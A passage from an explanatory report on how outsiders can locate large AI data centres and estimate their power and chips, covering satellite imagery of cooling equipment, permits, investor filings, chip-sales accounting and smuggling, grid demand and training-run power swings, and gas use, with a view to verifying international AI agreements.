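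*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. That seems a little too pessimistic for the newest sites, because AI racks need much more cooling than other racks. At Horinger, Huawei began clearing three zones on the same day, but Epoch AI counts only two as AI facilities because the third lacks dense cooling.

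### Calculating power from fans

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team focuses on cooling because it is a very useful clue to power consumption (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat, so its cooling capacity has to roughly match its power supply.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. The estimate of a site's IT power is then:

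IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The *cooling overhead* accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that the cooling plant also has to remove. It is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

At Google's site in Omaha, the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for one building's seven towers, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this because a permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

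144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling capacity. If the overhead is between 1 and Google's assumed peak PUE of 1.2, the formula gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for future chips. An analyst who relied on the towers alone would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

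Where Epoch AI can estimate power another way, such as by counting chips, the model's results fall between 77% and 118% of that reference value. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors. For a new site, Epoch AI's general margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is a better guide. Estimates this precise are good enough to identify a frontier campus, but not to determine which of two campuses is larger.

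The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. A smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

A more serious gap is that the model can't estimate power for Amazon's standard buildings, such as those at New Carlisle, because they have no visible fans. The site still has generators and a substation, and Amazon's buildings look enough alike for an analyst to recognise them. A haven that used a similar design of its own would be harder to identify.

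Substations can provide a second estimate. At Colossus 1, the Memphis utility had published the location and 150 MW capacity of one substation. Another substation looked about the same size in satellite images, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply 150 MW. The utility's statement gave the same figure. This method works best where a nearby substation of known capacity has the same design.

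### Knowing where to look

The New York Times had mentioned that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so Epoch AI's researchers searched Google Earth images of the county. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

Without the newspaper, the researchers would have had to search a much larger area than Madison County's roughly 1,900 km². They have found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings in the same Ohio business park as Meta's Prometheus, which they were looking for at the time. But they also already expected to find data centres there.

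Experts disagree about how well analysts could find data centres in satellite images without any leads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) accepts an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW and might fail below that. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even much larger ones from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic. It considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far.

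The 10 MW figure looks optimistic for a nationwide search, because small data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, which are very common. A frontier campus has 100 times as much power and usually involves clearing a large area of land, so there would be far fewer candidates.

A government could afford to search a whole country for data centres using commercial satellite images. At $15 per square kilometre, one set of images of the United Arab Emirates, about 84,000 km², would cost $1.3 million, though the sharpest images would cost many times more. It would be cheaper to list every large new construction site from free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharp images of only those. Skilled analysts would have to inspect the images, and the search would miss a campus underground or in an existing factory.

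### Horinger, without American permits

Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test of how much satellites can show where local authorities publish few documents. Epoch AI knew about the project from Huawei's announcement, but had to work out which buildings were running and how much power they had.

Moving cooling fans were the most useful sign that a building was operating. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI saw these smears on some cooling towers in June 2025 and concluded that the first building, with 42 MW of IT power, was operating. In March 2026, condensed water vapour was visible above that building's towers. Another building had towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it as fully operational. By 12 May, its fans were moving and cars were parked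 outside.

A third building followed in August and brought the total to 170 MW. For a fourth, Epoch AI found a local government notice that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and so estimated that the building would open in late December.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* (2026), a Spanish account of Epoch AI's work, describes how the researchers checked their total for the four buildings. From the cooling plant they estimated 286 MW, presumably of facility power, since the buildings' IT power is 216 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. The three figures are within about a third of one another, and the researchers obtained them without American-style permits.

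### Heat and exhaust in Memphis

Heat can show that a data centre's power plant is running, as fans do for the building. At Colossus 1, xAI had sought permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center in March 2025 showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were switched on, and ordinary photographs couldn't show whether this was true. The law centre then published thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

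Campaigners can fly a thermal camera over Memphis, but outsiders would need a thermal satellite to observe data centres in a haven that had closed its airspace. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's 3.5 m images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu also says it can tell which substation units are under load and whether only part of a campus is running.

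These are a seller's claims, and some are overstated. SatVu promises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but cloud blocks thermal infrared, and a single satellite can't watch a site continuously. When the company published the claims in January 2026, its first satellite had already failed and HotSat-2 was more than two months from launch. The basic idea is sound, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, whereas an empty building warms and cools with the weather.

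Exhaust gas provides independent evidence of which turbines are running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument to study the power plant that serves Colossus 2. TEMPO measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States hourly in daylight, but its pixels are 2 by 4.5 km, so it can't distinguish individual turbines.

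A single image was too noisy to show the plume clearly. The researchers therefore rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived. They tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys and found that it gave results 1.78 times too low. Correcting for this gives the average emissions after February 2026:

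489 kg an hour × 1.78 = 870 kg an hour

That is roughly 19 times what the site's March 2026 permit implied. The permit assumed catalytic pollution controls, but only 14 of the 69 turbines on site in late July had them.

The result is convincing for Colossus 2, partly because a nearby public power plant emitted only about 21 kg an hour, too little to explain the increase. But this method would not work well as an early warning. It first detected the plume in December 2025, about two months after the first chips were running, and Gauld and colleagues say that emissions at the permitted level would have been undetectable. A haven could avoid producing a detectable plume by fitting emission controls or using grid power. South Korea's GEMS instrument makes similar hourly measurements over much of Asia, including Johor, but not over the Gulf, where analysts would have to use satellites that pass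 over about once a day.

### Chips, owners and workloads

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to work out power consumption, chip numbers or chip types from satellite images. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power, but they were largely right about chips, because a roof hides the racks and chillers look the same whichever chips they cool.

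Epoch AI therefore infers the type and number of chips from other evidence. For Horinger, it used Huawei's chip sales and an assumed delay between sale and installation to estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Xataka, Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese counterparts. If Huawei had filled Horinger with Nvidia's chips instead, the campus could have had about 2.5 times as much computing capacity and looked the same from above.

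Ownership is often just as unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of IT power, more than Horinger, whose chips are only "possibly" ByteDance's. The user may be unknown even when the owner is known, because cloud companies rent out whole buildings under secret contracts. A government that wanted to restrict one developer might see the campus clearly and still not know whether that developer was using it.

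Satellite images can't show whether a campus is used to train a new model, serve customers or do something unrelated to AI. A large bitcoin mine gives off as much heat as an AI data centre with the same power consumption, and SatVu illustrates its thermal technology with one in Texas. Dense liquid cooling would suggest that a site is used for AI, but it wouldn't show whether the site is training a model or serving customers. At Bayin Ulanqab, the evidence that the site handles AI training comes from the operator's description.

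## What permits, company records and chip sales reveal

Documents can fill some of the gaps that satellite images leave. A permit application often gives a site's planned size before anyone clears the land, and chip sales roughly show who owns the world's AI hardware. But a haven could keep its permits private, and outsiders may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is.

### The paperwork of a large site

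In the United States, a data centre developer usually needs air, water and building permits, and many local governments post the documents online. Epoch AI often uses AI tools to search these databases. It also uses other documents, such as the tax agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas. The grid operator MISO reported large new customers in 2024. The contractor Mortensen has discussed its work on Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of chips at Abilene.

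| Document | What outsiders can learn | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number and size of generators and turbines | It leaves out grid power |
| Water permit | Type of cooling and rough amount of heat | Air-cooled sites need little water |
| Building permit | Address, number of buildings, sometimes floor plans | Plans change |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment and dates | Developers may build more or less than they promise |
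| Grid-queue entry | Power requested and rough location | Many entries are speculative |
| Investor filing | A company's total power, chips or spending | Figures often cover all sites together |
| Contractor's statement | Who is building and how far they have got | A contractor may know only its own part |
| Job advertisement | Town, employer and approximate opening date | The employer may be a subcontractor |

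Permits are especially useful for predicting what a site will become, because an image can't show a building that nobody has started. But permits record intentions, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original plans would have expected that phase too early.

### From an air permit to a power estimate

The air permit for the gas plant at Abilene covers ten turbines with a total capacity of 360 MW. If the plant were the campus's only source of power, a reader could divide by the peak PUE to estimate the IT power:

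360 MW ÷ 1.4 = 257 MW

The campus had 824 MW of IT power by November 2026, more than three times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the campus also draws grid power, which needs no air permit.

Epoch AI avoided this mistake by comparing estimates from six sources, including the substations, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Eight buildings would therefore need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe had planned.

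Backup generators need air permits too, and developers often install enough of them to run the whole site. The plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators. If each produced 2.5 MW, a common size, they could supply 595 MW. That would support about 500 MW of IT power, assuming the site's peak PUE is 1.2. The site's actual IT power could be lower if some generators are spares, or much higher if Amazon backs up only part of the site.

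Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. Estimating peak power from backup capacity would work fairly well for Huawei's campus at Horinger, which has 230 MW of backup for an estimated 286 MW of demand. The same method would give an estimate of zero for Meta's tents, which have no diesel generators.

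Permits can also differ from the equipment in use at a site. In May 2026, the permit for Colossus 2 listed 41 generators that xAI hadn't installed and left out the mobile turbines that were powering the site.

### What a company tells its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, and these can be precise enough to identify the chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 53,000 chips and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. Epoch AI takes the megawatts to mean IT power, so each added chip used:

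(360 − 70) MW ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) = 1,472 watts

An Nvidia H100 and its share of the server need 1,275 watts, or 1,454 watts after adding 14% for networking and other equipment. The two results are within about 1% of each other, so nearly all the new chips were probably H100s or the similar H200s.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power each quarter but not its chip numbers. Epoch AI estimated those from Nvidia's sales and calculated that the chips should have earned $4.93 billion in rent, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The assumed rental prices are rough, so some of the agreement may be luck, but a large hidden cluster would be hard to reconcile with accounts like these.

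None of this shows where CoreWeave's chips are. A private company or a government agency might not publish accounts at all.

### Shell companies and code names

Even in open societies, developers often keep a project quiet until they have bought the land, because landowners would raise their prices if they knew a technology giant was buying.

Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* describes some of the ways developers conceal a project. They buy land through new companies with unfamiliar names and give the project a code name. In the zoning application, they may request "light industrial" use or mention only "data processing", so residents who search council agendas for "data center" find nothing.

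In Coweta County, Georgia, early discussions of Project Sail involved rezoning rural land for light industry. The public first associated the project with Atlas Development. The property company Prologis is now developing it as a campus of nine data centre buildings with more than 370,000 square metres of floor space. In Indiana, environmental permit documents for "Project Louie" describe a campus of six buildings, although the code name may conceal the customer.

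Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, shows how long some details can stay private. Google bought the land in 2005 through a company called Design LLC, and local officials signed non-disclosure agreements. The press had identified Google as the owner by the following year, but the data centre's water use stayed secret for much longer. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for the figures in 2021, the city went to court to withhold them as a trade secret. The city dropped the case more than a year later and released records showing that Google had used about 1.34 million cubic metres in 2021, over a quarter of the city's water.

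A reader can turn that into a rough estimate of power. A cooling tower uses about 1.9 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour of heat, including the water that the operator drains away:

1,340,000 m³ ÷ 1.9 m³ per MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 80 MW

This is an annual average, and it would be too low if Google cooled part of the site without evaporating water. It may still explain why a company would treat its water bill as commercially sensitive.

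These methods hide a project's owner and purpose much better than they hide the construction site. The user can also stay unknown after the location is public. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, would have 3.5 million H100e by late 2027, more than twice as much as Colossus 2 has now, but it listed neither the owner of the chips nor the user.

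Public records don't necessarily give opponents time to act. In Ashville, Ohio, a developer applied for a data centre permit on a Friday. The village council passed an emergency moratorium on such permits the following Monday, but the permit was issued two days later, and the dispute went to court.

### When the government is a partner

In a haven, the government might issue the permits, run the electricity company and own a share of the data centre. It could then keep nearly all the local paperwork private, and outsiders would probably lose months of warning. Epoch AI says that without permits it can't predict a site's development as far ahead, especially before construction starts.

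Some documents would still be available. Chinese authorities published the notice that helped Epoch AI date the fourth building at Horinger. In the Gulf, trade journalists report on tenders and contracts, and foreign banks and suppliers have reasons to announce deals. Oracle, one of the partners in Stargate UAE, reports to American investors. An American export licence for chips also gives officials in Washington information about the buyer, though they may not publish it.

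A haven that wanted secrecy could avoid most of these disclosures by using its own money and builders, but avoiding foreign chip makers would be much harder.

### Counting the world's AI chips

*Chip accounting* compares the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number analysts can attribute to owners and known sites. This is possible because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need.

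Manufacturers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of chips by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten give this figure as a number of chips, but Epoch AI's underlying data are in H100e, so the number of physical chips is different.

| Owner | Computing capacity (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

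The first row can be roughly reconstructed. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million H100e. Adding xAI's 550,000 and CoreWeave's 850,000 gives 15.7 million.

Analysts used revenue and spending figures to estimate who bought these chips, rather than tracing each one. Nvidia told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies. Financial analysts then estimated each company's share, such as about 21% for Microsoft, and Epoch AI checked the results against what the companies spent on equipment. This method works well for companies that buy hundreds of thousands of chips a year but is much less informative about small buyers.

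"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own hardware, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. It also includes many government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, although companies mostly own them. Sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, so a haven's purchases could easily be among them without looking unusual.

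The remainder is also sensitive to mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips, which made the remainder too large by about 1 million H100e, as much computing capacity as the whole Abilene campus. Such errors will matter more as sales grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

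OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so they barely appear in ownership figures. Separate estimates of how much capacity leading developers use began with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How much Epoch AI has located

Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, 404 Media reported. Coverage reached 26% by 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*. It was 44% across 86 sites in September and 46% on 3 December, when the 90% interval was 30% to 79%.

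The early figure of 15% was the share that Epoch AI had found, and the other 85% wasn't secret. Coverage tripled in about a year mainly because Epoch AI studied more sites, including many that their owners had never tried to hide.

A chip might be missing from the database for several ordinary reasons. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it looks for large sites first. Some chips have been sold but aren't in a data centre yet, because manufacturers count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI estimates that if this delay averages three months, only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point.

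The 46% is a rough estimate because its interval is wide. Epoch AI would have found less than a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the bottom of the range and about four-fifths at the top.

### Chips that disappear after the sale

Estimates based on chip sales can be wrong if the buyer passes the chips on. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

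In a bigger case, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that sent most of them on to China.

All such allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have caught about a quarter of it, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

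The central estimate for smuggled chips equals nearly half the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so smugglers could in principle supply a large cluster. However, the evidence suggests that the chips went to many buyers. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government could combine such purchases, but using more dealers would increase the risk that one of them disclosed the sales.

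Large chip orders attract checks. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. The computing equipment for a gigawatt campus costs about $26 billion, more than 200 times as much. But the inspection of the broker's order may not have worked, because Epoch AI counts its chips among those allegedly smuggled to China.

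### Makers of turbines and transformers

Companies that sell power equipment also know a lot about their customers. A manufacturer needs details of the site to design a large transformer, and turbine makers often send engineers to install and service their machines. Some of this information becomes public. For example, outsiders could estimate the size of xAI's power plant fairly well from the rental company Solaris's commitments to xAI.

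A government could ask the three dominant makers of large gas turbines to report unusual orders. Transformers would be harder to follow, because they come from around 400 factories. The size of a campus's order relative to the market also matters. For a campus with 1 GW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4:

| Purchase | Amount needed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 chips | 1.17 million H100e | 6% of all AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 |
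| Gas turbines | 1.4 GW | 1.4% of worldwide orders in 2025 |
| Large transformers | 1.5 GVA | 0.03% of factories' annual capacity in 2025 |

Chips are the best purchase to track because, unlike turbines and transformers, they have few uses outside AI. An order for turbines or transformers from a national utility would arouse little suspicion, and a haven could also buy them from companies that don't share information with Western governments. Equipment orders would be more useful for checking a site that analysts already suspected, since a supplier could tell them whether the site's new power plant was meant to serve the public grid or the building next door.

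## What electricity and fuel use reveal

A builder who had quietly bought chips and turbines would still need energy to run them. A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. That much extra demand on a small country's grid would show in the national total almost at once, though ordinary growth could hide it on a large American grid. The utility has the most precise measurements, but in a country that served as a haven, it would probably be helping the builder.

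### Public totals and private meters

American grid operators publish total demand every few minutes, along with forecasts and electricity prices at thousands of points on the network. If a new campus draws power through a line that is already full, prices on its side of the line rise, and traders may notice. Capacity auctions, in which power stations commit to being available in a future year, show how much demand the operator expects but, like the other figures, don't identify individual customers.

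Only the utility and the grid operator have the meter readings from a particular substation, and even they may not know what a customer's computers are doing. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) is an alert from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards. In it, NERC asks grid companies to find out whether each site trains AI, serves AI users or mines cryptocurrency, and to install fault recorders. The alert isn't binding, and NERC had found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for such customers. FERC has ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026.

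These records would help the American government more than the public, because much of the information is confidential. A foreign government would have to get a haven's records by other means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid. It says that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, which would include a gigawatt campus.

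### Finding one gigawatt in a grid's total

Just before 8 a.m. on 22 July 2026, PJM's grid was supplying 99,984 MW. Another 1,000 MW would have raised this by 1%. Day-ahead forecasts of demand are typically wrong by about 2%, or 2,000 MW in this case, so a single day's figures would prove nothing. An analyst could average the errors over many days. If they were independent, the extra demand would be three times the remaining uncertainty after:

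days = (3 × forecast error ÷ extra demand)² = (3 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000)² = 36

The table applies the same formula to other grids. The Kuwaiti and Bahraini figures are approximate, and Bahrain's leave out its aluminium smelter.

| Grid | Demand | Share added by 1 GW | Days until it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, July morning | 100 GW | 1% | 36 |
| ERCOT, record peak | 90 GW | 1.1% | 29 |
| Kuwait, summer peak | 17 GW | 6% | 1 |
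| Bahrain, summer peak | 4 GW | 25% | Less than 1 |
| Bahrain, winter | 2 GW | 50% | Less than 1 |

The American figures are too optimistic because other customers' demand also grows. PJM expects demand to grow by an average of about 500 MW every 36 days through 2030. An analyst would see demand rising but couldn't tell whether one campus was responsible.

Opening a campus in stages would hide it even better on a large grid, but hardly at all on a small one. A 200 MW first phase would stand out on Bahrain's grid within two days. Bahrain's government could, however, stop publishing hourly demand, or cut the smelter's production enough to keep total demand unchanged. If it published only an annual peak, outsiders might wait a year for the figure.

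### The rhythm of a training run

A training run's electricity use is very steady from hour to hour because it keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while demand from people using AI rises and falls with their waking hours. But the chips in a training run work in step and regularly pause together to exchange results. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026) reports that a site's power can then drop from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recover just as quickly.

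*EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop for a single Nvidia H100 at 80%, within milliseconds. If 50,000 of these 700-watt chips paused at once, demand would fall by:

50,000 × 700 W × 0.8 = 28 MW

Bitcoin mines and smelters also draw steady power, but their equipment doesn't need to pause in unison every few seconds. Power swings from such pauses are therefore probably the best electrical clue that a site is training a model. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives two frequency ranges for these swings, 0.1 to 1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and 5 to 59 Hz.

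In July 2025, operators at Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia's data-centre region, noticed similar swings of 10–15 MW on a transmission line, repeating every 2.5 seconds. Another line had just failed, so they suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) used substation sensors to trace the swings to a 100 MW data centre that was operating normally. The frequency of its swings had changed several times since it opened a year earlier, from 0.7 Hz to mostly 0.2 Hz and then 0.4 Hz. AI training would explain this, but the paper doesn't establish what the computers were doing.

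The swings faded quickly with distance. The nearest power station, with 700 MW of capacity, showed no relevant effect, because the network had spread them across many lines and transformers. Anyone without access to the local substations would have missed the swings.

A small grid would dilute the swings much less. Suppose a 1 GW campus swung by the same proportion, up to 75 MW above and below its average, on a 50 Hz grid with 10,000 MVA of generators running. Mughees and colleagues give a formula for how fast a change in demand moves the grid's frequency. It depends on the inertia constant, a measure of the energy stored in the spinning generators, which is 4 seconds in this example:

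rate of change = (75 × 50) ÷ (2 × 4 × 10,000) = 0.047 Hz per second

size of a swing repeating at 0.4 Hz = 0.047 ÷ (2π × 0.4) = 0.019 Hz

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a sensor plugged into any wall socket in the country could probably pick up such a regular beat. A neighbouring country on the same grid could also record it. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the UAE and Oman have linked, synchronised grids, though the larger combined system would weaken the signal. In the eastern United States, with perhaps 50 times as many generators as in the example, the beat would change the frequency by less than 0.001 Hz. These are rough estimates that ignore how generators and other customers respond.

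However, a builder can remove the swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps power use up during the pauses by making the hardware do extra work. It eliminated the training pulses on a large cluster but wasted some electricity. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that would turn a sudden drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A haven with a small grid would want this kind of smoothing anyway, because large repeated swings could damage its generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to classify workloads from power consumption when a state is trying to cheat, and smoothing is one way a state could make it harder.

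Even a cooperative utility can struggle to interpret its own data. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) studied a two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in another part of Dominion's grid. Staff first noticed it as flickering at three substations. It came from a data centre, probably from power electronics reacting to a weak grid rather than from AI training. Dominion stored only 30 readings a second, too few to distinguish 14.7 Hz from 15.3 Hz, but a fault recorder had saved six minutes of the raw waveform. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) recommend considering such recordings alongside data from ordinary grid sensors, although storing and sending them continuously takes a lot of capacity.

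### Disturbances that travel

Much larger events are visible from far away. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. The protection systems of nearby data centres responded to the disturbance by switching to backup power. According to PJM, 2,970 MW of load disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators brought the imbalance within its normal limit after nine minutes.

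Sensors in homes thousands of miles away recorded the change in frequency, according to Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million home sensors. The large voltage swings occurred mostly in Northern Virginia and neighbouring Maryland. An observer with many sensors could therefore use frequency to estimate how much demand had disappeared and voltage to find roughly where.

The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz after the loss of about 3.9 GW of load, and at 60.047 Hz in July 2024, when a similar fault removed 1.5 GW. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the 2024 loss was spread over about 60 connection points at 25–30 substations. If the frequency was close to 60 Hz before each event, it rose by 0.024 to 0.031 Hz per gigawatt lost. A single 1 GW campus that suddenly disconnected would therefore cause a detectable rise in frequency across the eastern half of the United States.

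Such a trace wouldn't identify the campus as an AI site, because cryptocurrency mines can produce one too. Mughees and colleagues list 26 incidents in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which mines cut their demand by more than 100 MW during a disturbance. A haven could also prevent most such drops in demand by setting its equipment to tolerate brief voltage dips.

Household sensors can also measure *harmonics*, distortions of the smooth wave of alternating current at multiples of its normal frequency. Power electronics in data centres can produce them. Bloomberg analysed readings from about 770,000 American homes between February and October 2024. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 32 km of major data centres, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, and Data Center Dynamics reports that over three quarters of the highly distorted readings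 were within 80 km. But harmonics would be weak evidence for an unknown site, because data centres cluster near cities, which have many other sources of distortion, and filters can remove much of the distortion that data centres produce.

| Trace | Who could observe it | From how far |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | The utility, or anyone if it publishes hourly totals | Anywhere, with the data |
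| Training swings | The utility; on a small grid, probably anyone with a sensor | Nearby substations on a large grid, the whole country on a small one |
| Sudden disconnection | Anyone with a frequency sensor | The whole connected grid |
| Flicker and large voltage changes | The utility, neighbours | The surrounding region |
| Harmonics | Anyone with enough sensors | Tens of kilometres, with many false leads |

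### Sites that burn their own fuel

A campus with no grid connection leaves none of these electrical traces outside its fence, but it has to get fuel. A simple-cycle turbine needs about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to an efficiency of 38%. For a steady 1 GW:

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu = 216 billion Btu a day

At about 1,000 Btu per cubic foot, this is roughly 0.22 billion cubic feet, or 6 million cubic metres. An efficient combined-cycle plant would need about 0.13 billion cubic feet.

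A high-pressure pipeline half a metre wide could carry this much gas. Workers have to clear a strip of land to bury it, so satellite images would show the route during construction. If the campus used liquefied gas instead, it would need about 10,000 cubic metres of liquid a day. That is more than 200 road tankers, with one arriving every six or seven minutes. A large gas ship could deliver 17 days' supply, but the campus would need a terminal.

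Operators of American interstate pipelines, unlike those whose pipelines stay within Texas, must publish how much gas customers have scheduled at each delivery point, so analysts can often follow a power plant's fuel use from day to day. Most havens would have no such rule, and in a big gas-producing country the campus would use only a small share of the gas. In the UAE, which uses roughly 7 billion cubic feet a day, a campus using 0.22 billion would account for about 3%. Importing countries would find it harder to hide the fuel, because the exporting country and the shipping companies would have their own records.

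The plant's exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, including the nitrogen dioxide that satellites measure. At 25 parts per million, a common level for a turbine without catalytic controls, a 1 GW plant would emit about 375 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Good controls might reduce this to 2.5 parts per million, or 38 kg an hour. Gauld and colleagues' satellite method detected about 870 kg an hour at Colossus 2 but would have missed the roughly 46 kg an hour that its permit implied. The method could therefore miss a carefully built gigawatt plant but might detect one built in a hurry with rented turbines.

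Emission controls don't remove the heat or the carbon dioxide. At 38% efficiency, the campus and its power plant would together release 2.6 GW of heat, and about 11,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. Thermal images could show that the turbines were running, but an ordinary power station of the same size would look much the same in them.

The power lines may be a better clue, because a gigawatt power station without large lines leading away must be supplying something nearby. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. If the plant also served the public grid, outsiders would need to know both its fuel use and its electricity exports to notice that a gigawatt was not reaching the grid.

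### Illegal bitcoin mines as a test

Illegal cryptocurrency miners have tried for years to hide their electricity use from utilities. Their cases show what a utility can find when it is looking, but the comparison is only partial, because a haven's utility would know about the campus and could help conceal it.

A utility can compare the electricity that passes through a local transformer with the total on its customers' meters:

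unexplained use = transformer reading − customers' readings − normal losses

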